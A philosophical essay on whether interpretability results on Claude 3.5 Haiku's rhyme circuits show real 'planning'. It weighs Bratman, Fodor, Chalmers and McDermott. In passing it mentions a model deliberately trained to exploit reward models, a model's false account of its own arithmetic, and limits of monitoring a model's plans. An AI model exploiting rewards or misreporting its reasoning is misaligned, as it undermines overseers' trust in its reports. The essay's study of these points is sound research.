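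The interpretability condition is harder to assess. Injecting "rabbit" once produced "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the word, the animal, or small furry animals more generally. This ambiguity need not mean that the feature fails the condition. Smith and colleagues describe someone who arrives at work and realises that their keycard is at home. There may be no answer to whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or somewhere else, but the belief that it is at home still explains why they can't get in. Human beliefs can have imprecise contents, and so can a feature that is about rabbits.

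The original argument also concerned a different kind of state from the one seen in the circuits. Ramsey, Stich and Garon were concerned with what a network has stored in its connections. Philosophers call such standing beliefs dispositional, and call beliefs that are active at the moment occurrent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's weights would hold the dispositional kind and its activity the occurrent kind. "Rabbit" on the newline is occurrent, so it could meet all three conditions even if the model's standing knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas met none of them.

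Attempts to edit such knowledge have had mixed success. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as expected if it had acquired a new belief. But given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could recall the tower from the city as well as the city from the tower, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

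### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the same time

Even a discrete, interpretable cause might not be a plan. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions differ from desires because they involve commitment. Someone may want both to finish a report tonight and to go to the cinema, but deciding to finish the report settles what they will do. They then work out how to do it, stop considering conflicting options, and don't reconsider without good reason. Bratman also held that a rational person's intentions must be achievable together, given their beliefs.

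Bratman illustrated this with someone who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that it's impossible to hit both targets, but goes for both because each is so hard to hit. According to Bratman, the player aims at each target without intending to hit each one, because it would be irrational to intend two things that can't both happen.

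At the newline, Haiku is in much the same position. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both active, and the line can end in only one of them. So by Bratman's standard the model doesn't yet intend to write "rabbit", and saying that it planned the word is misleading. The model might be closer to someone who has two options in mind and hasn't chosen.

A language model may do better to keep two candidates than to settle on one. Software usually picks each token partly at random from the model's probabilities, so the line may not continue with the most probable wording. If "His hunger was" continues with "a" instead of "like", "habit" may become the easier ending. A poet has less reason to keep a second candidate, because a poet chooses every word.

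Bratman also allowed plans to be partial. Someone can decide to spend next week in London and choose a train later. Haiku's plan might similarly be to end on a rhyme for "grab it", with the exact word left open. The suppression tests fit this quite well, since the model still rhymed when researchers suppressed "rabbit" but not when they suppressed the sound.

The injection tests fit poorly with the idea that the model commits to a rhyme. A person committed to a rhyme who happened to think of "green" would reject it, because it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Ruling out such options is one of the main functions of intentions in Bratman's account. Haiku usually ended the line with the injected word even though that broke the rhyme. Unless the steering was too strong, the model's aim of rhyming didn't rule out options as a commitment would.

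There is less evidence about whether the aim resists disturbance. One test would be to insert words that lead away from the planned ending and see whether the model returns to it. In a similar test, Hanna and Ameisen turned off the steering partway through a line, and the Qwen-3 models often returned to their original rhyme. But those models could still read the first line, so they may have worked out the rhyme again from it rather than kept the original aim.

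The words before the ending are better evidence for another part of Bratman's account, working out the means to an end. In Haiku, "rabbit" promoted the comparison that led up to it. This falls short of deliberating about means, because the researchers have no evidence that the model compared ways of reaching its ending. But the ending did influence the choice of means, which a mere wish to write "rabbit" would not guarantee.

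### A word is not yet an intention

Chalmers raises a different problem, about what kind of thing a feature is. He distinguishes concepts, such as *rabbit*, from propositions, such as *the line ends in "rabbit"*, and both from attitudes, such as believing that the line will end that way, or wanting or intending it to. The differences matter a great deal for safety. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a prediction, or an assumption made for the sake of argument.

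Chalmers argues that sparse features are better suited to finding concepts than to finding propositions or attitudes. He was discussing sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders but re-express a model's activity at one place rather than the computation between two. He proposes a more ambitious goal, thought logging, which would list a system's attitudes as they change. One entry for a chess program might be "Goal: I win this game of chess", and another might give a probability that a certain move will win. For the carrot couplet, a log of active features would contain "rabbit" and "habit". A thought log would also have to record whether the model was aiming at these words, expecting them or only associating them with carrots.

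The features on the newline make this problem worse because they seem to represent their words in any context. The "rabbit" feature should also be active when the model reads a story about a rabbit, which no one would call planning, so the feature on its own is not an intention.

Fodor's theory suggests a reply. On his view, a person who fears a rabbit and a person who wants one use the same inner word, and the attitude depends on what the rest of the mind does with the sentence containing it. This theory would predict a feature that represents "rabbit" in every context. The intention would consist in that feature being active where the model uses it to choose a line's ending.

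The test that injected "green" at one position at a time gives this reply some support, though from only one poem, since the word mattered only at the newline. The missing part of the proposition, that the word is to end the next line, might not need its own representation if the word's location conveys it. Similarly, "eggs" on a shopping list means "buy eggs" without the word "buy".

Researchers can sometimes test whether a model has combined concepts into a proposition. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds people's names in a model's activity, another finds countries, and a third detects which name belongs with which country. Together they recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". A similar test could use a four-line poem with two candidate endings active at once and check whether the model links each word to its own line. Finding those links would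 be better evidence of a proposition than finding both words.

It would still leave open whether the model intends the ending or predicts it. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list.

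It is hard to decide whether the activity at the newline is more like the detective's list or the shopper's. During its initial training, a language model reads couplets written by people, and activity for a likely rhyme helps it predict the poet's next words. If the poet chooses another word, training adjusts the model, so the activity behaves like the detective's list. When the model writes its own couplet, the same activity helps to produce the ending, and nothing outside the model can show it to be wrong, which makes it more like the shopper's list. Later training that rewards good verse may strengthen this second use. The interventions show that the representation guides the writing, so it is not a prediction that has no effect on the output, but a prediction that makes itself come true would produce the same results.

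### What philosophers make of language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat inner representation and action as separate questions, and argue that language models do represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing that activity changed the model's moves to suit the altered board. The experiments on "rabbit" and "Texas" provide the same kind of evidence, since researchers there also read the model's activity and intervened on it.

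Goldstein and Levinstein also think language models meet a condition they attribute to Fodor, that inner representations must interact in ways that match everyday reasoning. Part of their evidence seems to count against this. They cite a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum we do with hours on a clock. It first memorised its training examples and later found a general method, which mapped the numbers onto a circle and added them there. That method is good evidence against memorisation, but it isn't how people add, and neither is Haiku's combination of an estimate and a last digit. A network can compute an answer properly without reasoning in the way its users imagine, so the argument about Texas needs its own evidence and not just a general claim that models reason.

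Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The objection they take most seriously is that a small change in a prompt can change what a model does. In response, they suggest that each conversation may contain a separate agent with its own goals, or that a more stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the different answers.

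The idea of separate agents fits the couplets fairly well, since the request for a rhyme creates an aim that lasts for two lines. But some of the instability is in the circuits themselves. Activity for "accountant" led Qwen-3 models to write "an" after a definition, but seldom in the middle of a children's story. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether representations that don't reliably guide behaviour across prompts can count as beliefs, and the same doubt applies to plans. The best evidence for a stable aim of pleasing someone comes from the model that researchers deliberately gave that aim by training it to exploit reward models.

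They expect the question to become easier for people who, like Fodor, think that having a mind depends on inner representations, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. For interpretationists, who think it depends on whether behaviour makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires, language models' behaviour provides more limited evidence than human behaviour does. The rhyme circuits partly support this. We have learned much more from them about how a representation guides a line than we could have from couplets, but not which attitude the representation belongs to.

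Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin from the opposite view, which they call bibliotechnism. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others have compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or desires. A model's original verse might seem to refute this view, since a library doesn't compose new lines.

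They argue that the originality of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" is no evidence that the model meant anything by it. A simple program could take a sentence about Shakespeare and replace his name with another, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence may be new, but it is still meaningful because its words and grammar come from people who meant something by them. In the same way, a new couplet could get its meaning from the human verse in the training text.

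Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnism has more trouble with cases where a model invents a name for something new and goes on using it. No earlier text used that name for that thing, so the name can't get its reference from earlier text. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain such cases simply, and an interpretationist takes a good explanation of this kind as evidence that the model has them. Their conclusion depends on interpretationism having some chance of being true.

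This argument can hold alongside a circuit-level explanation if, as Chalmers argues, one event can have several good explanations. We could then explain a line of verse both by tracing how features caused one another and by citing the model's intentions. Chalmers accepts that an account of the algorithm will often predict better, but an account in terms of goals can be easier to understand, gives reasons for what the system did, and covers cases that share no algorithm. This defends using mental descriptions alongside circuits, but it doesn't show that any particular description is correct. The model, for example, gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

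### How little a plan could be

The last premise, that whatever plays the role of a plan is a plan, is attractive because we identify many things by what they do. Dennett applies this principle to representations in *True Believers*, where he holds that an inner feature can be a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that we can predict from its beliefs and goals. If he is right, it doesn't matter that Haiku's "rabbit" consists of numbers while a poet's consists of activity in neurons.

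The principle gives strange results if the role is too simple. A short program could pick a word from a rhyming dictionary, store it, and then choose a template to suit it, such as "like a starving ___" for animals and "a powerful ___" for habits. The stored word causes the ending and also affects the words before it, so the program passes Hanna and Ameisen's tests for forward and backward planning in language models. It even selects a single word in advance, which Haiku apparently doesn't, yet few people would say that it intends to write about a rabbit.

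One response is to accept that the program has a plan of a modest kind. Chalmers similarly recommends that researchers speak of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind, so that a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. Haiku would then have a plan too, with a far wider range of possible endings and ways of reaching them than the program has. In this sense of "plan", the argument succeeds and supports a claim about inner causes, at least for the poems in which researchers found the features. But it no longer supports much of what people may infer from the word, such as that the model has settled on its ending or would defend it against interference.

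The other response is to make the role of a plan more demanding by requiring Bratman's commitment or Fodor's inner sentences. The rhyming program then has no plan, but the premise that "rabbit" plays the role of a plan loses most of its support, because existing experiments either haven't tested for these requirements or have given unfavourable results. Showing that Haiku meets the modest requirements doesn't establish that it has a plan in the demanding sense.

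Chalmers suspects that disputes of this kind are partly verbal, since several notions are close to what we call belief and a system may satisfy some but not others. The same seems true of "plan". But researchers with access to the model could find out by experiment whether Haiku would reject an ending that doesn't rhyme if the steering were gentler, or return to "rabbit" after someone had written a few unhelpful words into its line.

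## Whether "planning" only renames the mechanism

In the modest sense of "plan", Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme if an early representation of "rabbit" led it to write both that word and some of the words before it. A critic can accept this and still object that the word "plan" no longer does any work:

1. The circuit explains everything that talk of a plan explained, including why the line rhymed, why it led naturally to its ending, and why it changed when researchers suppressed "rabbit".
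2. A term that adds no prediction to an explanation we already have is only a label for it.
3. "Planning" is therefore only a label for the circuit.

This renaming argument is consistent with all the experiments and doesn't depend on a theory of what a mind is. It also explains why mental words seemed useful before 2025, when observers couldn't see what happened at the newline and had little else to go on. On this view, calling the traced circuit "planning" adds nothing, just as doctors who have traced a fever to a bacterium learn nothing more by saying that the patient has a feverish illness. The label may also mislead people into expecting things that don't follow from the circuit.

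### Names that assume the answer

The worry about misleading names is much older than language models. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", because the programmer has not yet shown that the loop understands anything. He suggested giving the loop a meaningless name, such as G0034, and then trying to convince people that G0034 understands something.

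Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the complaint to benchmarks. A benchmark named after reading comprehension tests only a limited version of that skill, but a high score sounds like a measure of the whole skill. Models have improved a lot since 2021, but the point about names doesn't depend on how good they are. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics*, McDermott's phrase returned to debates about AI in 2025 and 2026.

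Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they name what a brain region is doing. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes a common mistake called reverse inference. Researchers know that a region is active when people experience reward, find the same region active in a new experiment, and conclude that the new subjects experienced reward too. One team used such activity in rats to conclude that suckling pups is more rewarding than cocaine. These conclusions don't follow, because other processes may activate the same region.

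Poldrack measured how much evidence a reverse inference can provide. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area, a region long associated with language. The cube was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't:

$$\frac{166/869}{199/2353} \approx \frac{0.191}{0.085} \approx 2.3$$

Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a task involved language should raise this to 69% after seeing the activity. This is weak evidence by the usual convention, because the ratio is below 3. The ratio was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one, so the strength of the inference also depended on how finely Poldrack divided the brain.

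In the couplets, the rabbit features' activity on the newline is weak evidence of a plan by itself. We would also need to know how often a word feature is active there when the model isn't planning. It could be fairly often, because Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the newline even in large models that hardly used that information.

The interventions on Haiku provide causal evidence that Poldrack's data lacked, since brain scans record activity without changing it. They directly test whether an early representation causes the ending and shapes the words before it, so if planning means only this, no reverse inference is needed. If planning also requires commitment or an intention, inferring it from the rabbit features is still a reverse inference.

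The meaning of such a ratio also depends on the categories it compares. In the model that researchers trained to exploit reward models, the feature for those models' flaws was active 100 times as often in conversations as in the same messages without the conversation format. That ratio, far above Poldrack's 2.3, is strong evidence that the feature tracks the format, but by itself it isn't strong evidence that the model has a goal. Poldrack similarly says that the categories in his database, such as "memory" and "reasoning", are too coarse to match the mind's actual divisions.

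Reverse inference is sometimes useful. Many researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict until others found that effort activates it without any conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study, discusses this case but still describes rejecting every reverse inference as too pessimistic. Poldrack himself regards the method as an imperfect tool that can suggest new hypotheses. Neuroscientists have since turned to decoding methods, the counterpart of probes, but Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, urges caution about the conclusions they draw from those too.

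### Choices that go into a circuit

Human judgement enters a published circuit well before anyone adds the word "planning", whereas the renaming argument assumes that researchers first describe the mechanism without mental words. Lindsey and colleagues describe their feature labels as very rough interpretations and their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They group features by hand and leave out some groups with weaker effects.

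Their work on different languages shows how much can depend on such decisions. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and concluded that very similar circuits produced the three answers. The groups they treated as multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 (about three quarters) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (just over a third) appeared in all three trimmed graphs.

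An intervention gives the claim better support, because its result doesn't depend on how anyone counts the features. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, both taken from English prompts, the model produced a synonym in each language.

Researchers who use other tools make similar choices. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept a neuron only if it contributed at least half a percent of the total score they were explaining, and they excluded 12 neurons by hand. Jacopin had to define "plan-like" features before he could search for them on the newlines of poems. He counted a feature if at least two of the 20 words it most promoted belonged to the right rhyme group, or if it pointed closely enough towards the target word. By this criterion, plan-like features were no more common on newlines than in the middle of lines. Anyone can repeat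 the count, but a different criterion might give a different result.

Automatic labelling removes some of this judgement. In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one copy of the model describes the activity in ordinary English and a second copy reconstructs the activity from the description, so the description has to contain real information. But describing "rabbit" as the planned ending might help the second copy no more than describing it as the likely ending.

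Deleting the word "planning" wouldn't make the account of the carrot couplet purely mechanical, because the account would still refer to features for rabbits, rhymes and comparisons. Researchers identified those features by reading texts and recognising what the texts had in common.

### Starting again from neurons

Researchers also choose the unit of description. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* described uninterpretable neurons as a serious obstacle and proposed using learned features instead. Researchers decide how many features to learn, and a larger set gives a finer-grained view of the model. If the Texas or rabbit features appeared only at some set sizes, the explanation built on them might reflect the method more than the model.

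Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. Researchers had measured an MLP's output after the network had mixed its neurons' contributions together, and had estimated each unit's influence with a noisy method. Arora and colleagues tested the alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B with phrases such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". To score a circuit $C$, they replaced the activity of every unit outside it with an average value and calculated

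$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. A second test replaced the circuit and kept everything else, which should give a score of 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters. Measuring neurons before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of influence, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, matching learned features.

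Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

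The broad account of the Dallas example holds across different units of analysis. Transcoder features in Haiku and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B both include a group for Texas that affects the answer, and word directions in later Claude models gave similar results for the spider question. It would be surprising if the intermediate concept were an artifact of all three methods, given how different they are. The details, such as the boundary between "Dallas" and "Texas", vary more with the unit used.

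The rhyme-planning account has less support of this kind. Three tools have found candidate rhyme words early in the line in Claude models, but all three come from Anthropic. In small open models, Jacopin found that the size of a steering effect depended more on the transcoder than on the model. Tracing a couplet neuron by neuron in a model that uses the newline, such as Gemma 3 27B, would be a useful check.

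Returning to neurons doesn't remove the need for interpretation either. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as one concept. A neuron that is active for both Houston and Dallas has two meanings if each city is a separate concept, but one if "large city in Texas" is a concept. They therefore found it most useful to describe neurons mainly by their role in circuits, and treat similarities between the texts that activate them as secondary. Calling part of a model's computation a "plan" also describes it by its role.

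### The rabbit result without the word "plan"

McDermott's G0034 suggests a way to test the renaming argument. We can describe the rabbit result with meaningless names and see which predictions we lose:

*Two groups of units, A and B, are active at the newline, and units active on an earlier word raise both. A raises the score of word 1 at the end of the next line, and B raises the score of word 2 there. A also raises group C, which raises the score of word 3 in the middle of the line.*

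Word 1 is "rabbit", word 2 is "habit" and word 3 is "like".

| Intervention | Prediction from the neutral description | Prediction from "the model plans its ending" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress A but keep the rest of the line | Word 2 replaces word 1 | Another suitable ending | "habit" |
| Suppress A and let the model write the line | Word 3 becomes less likely | The earlier words change to suit the new ending | "a powerful habit" |
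| Activate units for another word in 25 other poems | None | The line leads to that word | The line ended in that word in 70% of cases |
| Boost units for a noun that takes "an" | None | "An" becomes more likely | Yes in larger Qwen-3 models after a definition, seldom in a story |

The neutral description is better for the new rhyme because it gives the exact word. For the reshaped line, the description predicts that "like" will become less probable but not what will replace it. It predicts nothing about other poems or about articles, because it describes the circuit behind one couplet.

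A critic could fairly complain that this compares one circuit with a general term. We can make the neutral description general too:

*If units that promote a word are active well before the model can write it, the model becomes more likely to write that word later, and more likely to write words that lead to it in the meantime.*

This recovers the lost predictions without any mental vocabulary, and it is very close to Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. If "planning" has that meaning, the renaming argument is right about the word, which only abbreviates the sentence above and could be replaced by a label such as "G0034".

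But "planning" is more than another name for the circuit. The general claim about planning also covers poems and models that nobody has traced, so it doesn't follow from the circuit for the carrot couplet. If the word only renamed that circuit, it wouldn't yield predictions about these other cases, but it does. Those predictions were mostly right for the 25 other poems, and right about articles only in some models and settings.

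The more of the vocabulary we remove, the more predictions we lose. If we described group A only as a set of units that raise the score of the word "rabbit", we would have no reason to expect that activating it could produce "a timid hare", as it once did. That output is much less surprising if we label the group with the animal as well as the word.

The ordinary word "plan" also suggests predictions that the neutral sentence doesn't, and these have done worse. Someone who pictured a poet's plan would wrongly expect Haiku to reject "green" for breaking the rhyme, or to have the whole word "bomb" in mind before it spelled out the acronym. McDermott's warning applies to these extra expectations. A technical definition removes them only for readers who remember it, and the Haiku paper does little to remind them. In their introduction, Lindsey and colleagues put quotation marks around "in its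 head" and "metacognitive", but not around forward or backward planning.

### Money, jade and a wooden peg

Jerry Fodor gave a general reason to think that higher-level terms do more than rename mechanisms. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, discusses Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a cheque. To reduce a law of economics to physics, we would need to match each economic term with a single physical kind:

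$$S_1x \rightarrow S_2x \qquad S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x \qquad P_1x \rightarrow P_2x$$

The first formula is the economic law, the last is a physical law, and the two in the middle connect their terms. Fodor thinks the middle two will rarely hold. The physical description of a monetary exchange would be a long list joined by "or", and we have no reason to expect a law of physics about everything on the list. Economists can still say true and interesting things about all monetary exchanges.

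Fodor thought psychology was probably in the same position. Nervous systems may achieve the same psychological end in many different ways, and a machine might fit a psychological description without having any neurons. He accepted that each mental event could be a physical event, but not that this would let neuroscience replace the vocabulary of psychology.

Rhyming fits Fodor's account well. Haiku prepares candidate words at the newline, Gemma 3 27B moves rhyme information there, and Qwen-3 14B retrieves the first line's sound partway through the second line. The prediction that the second line will rhyme with the first applies to all three. "Rhyming" can't be another name for Haiku's circuit, because Qwen-3 rhymes without it.

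It's less clear that "planning" is a good general term, one that lets us apply what we learn from one case to others. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pointed out that "jade" fails in this respect because it covers two different minerals, and we learn little about one by testing samples of the other. Much of what researchers learned about planning from Haiku, including the role of the newline, didn't carry over to most open models, though the words before the rhyme still tend to suit it. Calling what all these models do "planning" captures that similarity but hides differences in when and where each model prepares its ending, and in what it represents.

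Hilary Putnam defended higher-level explanations with a simpler example, which Sober (1999) describes and then criticises in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides fits through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought the shapes and sizes explain this, while a description of every molecule would add a mass of irrelevant detail. He also thought the explanation from shape was better because it is more general.

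Sober replies that an explanation with more detail than we want is still an explanation, and that laws about the details are valuable as well as general ones. The peg's molecules help explain the result because they give the peg its shape, whereas its green colour makes no difference. Similarly, Sober argues, even if different cigarettes contained different carcinogens, studying those chemicals would still help explain why smokers get cancer.

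Which explanation of a couplet is better depends on the question. The conventions of rhyme explain why so many models follow a line ending in "-ight" with another "-ight" better than a list of attention heads does. But they don't explain why changing the activity at the newline redirects the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B but hardly ever in Llama 3.1 70B. A safety team that wanted to read a model's plans before the model acted on them would be asking the second kind of question. If the team monitored only the newline, it could read the coming rhyme in Llama from activity that the model doesn't use.

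### A sketch that the mechanism fills in

In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* (2011), Piccinini and Craver reject the separation between psychology and neuroscience that Fodor defended. A functional analysis explains an ability by dividing it into simpler ones. For example, we might divide the ability to write a couplet into choosing an ending and leading up to it. They argue that such an analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation when researchers fill in the missing parts.

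On this view, "the model plans its ending" is a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out where the plan is, when it forms, what it represents and how it affects the words in between. Haiku's circuit supplies most of these details, and circuits in other models would supply different ones.

The renaming argument is largely right about mechanisms that have been fully described, because the full description makes a rough one like "planning" unnecessary for that case. But researchers need the rough description first, to know what to look for. Unlike a label, a rough description can also be wrong. For example, the addition method taught in schools is a rough description of how Haiku might add 36 and 59, and the circuit doesn't match it.

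*Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* asks how far psychological and neural models can differ about causal structure, and how we should reconcile them when they conflict. Piccinini and Craver's view clearly implies that, for addition, we should abandon the idea that the model carried the 1. We can still say that it added correctly, because that description doesn't depend on the method.

*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* suggests that the disagreement about sketches may depend on the nature of tasks. If what a task is doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs it, analysing the task is different from describing the mechanism. Writing a rhyming couplet seems to be such a task, because the conventions of verse determine what counts as a rhyme, and they would be the same if no language model existed. An account of what a couplet requires, such as a sound to match and a thought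 to complete, is therefore not a sketch of any circuit that writes one.

"Rhyming" names a task, so the word can apply to every model that succeeds, however it does so. To say that a model plans its rhymes is to make a claim about its mechanism, which researchers can find to be false, as Nainani and colleagues apparently did when Gemma 2 2B wrote "habit". If we called every model that rhymes a planner, we could no longer describe that discovery.

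### Mental terms as a working vocabulary

Some AI researchers defend mental terms for practical reasons. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) reviews AI systems that keep records of their own processing. It notes that developers sometimes name parts of these systems after human concepts only incidentally, which is the habit McDermott complained about, but it also reports an argument for using such terms deliberately. People will think of AI agents in human terms anyway, so a system whose model of itself resembles human reasoning should be easier to predict and control. Existing psychological theories also save developers from inventing new ones, and concepts such as memory and attention are specific enough to be useful while still covering many kinds of AI system.

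The argument about prediction holds only if the terms accurately describe what the model does. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 was familiar, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict the model's mistakes. An accurate description would have been more useful to them, even if it was unfamiliar.

In a language model, "attention" names an exact calculation, so researchers use the word without concluding that the model is aware of anything. "Planning" has no such agreed definition, as the conflicting verdicts on open models showed. Until it has one, readers will learn more from "changing the newline changes the rhyme" than from "the model plans".
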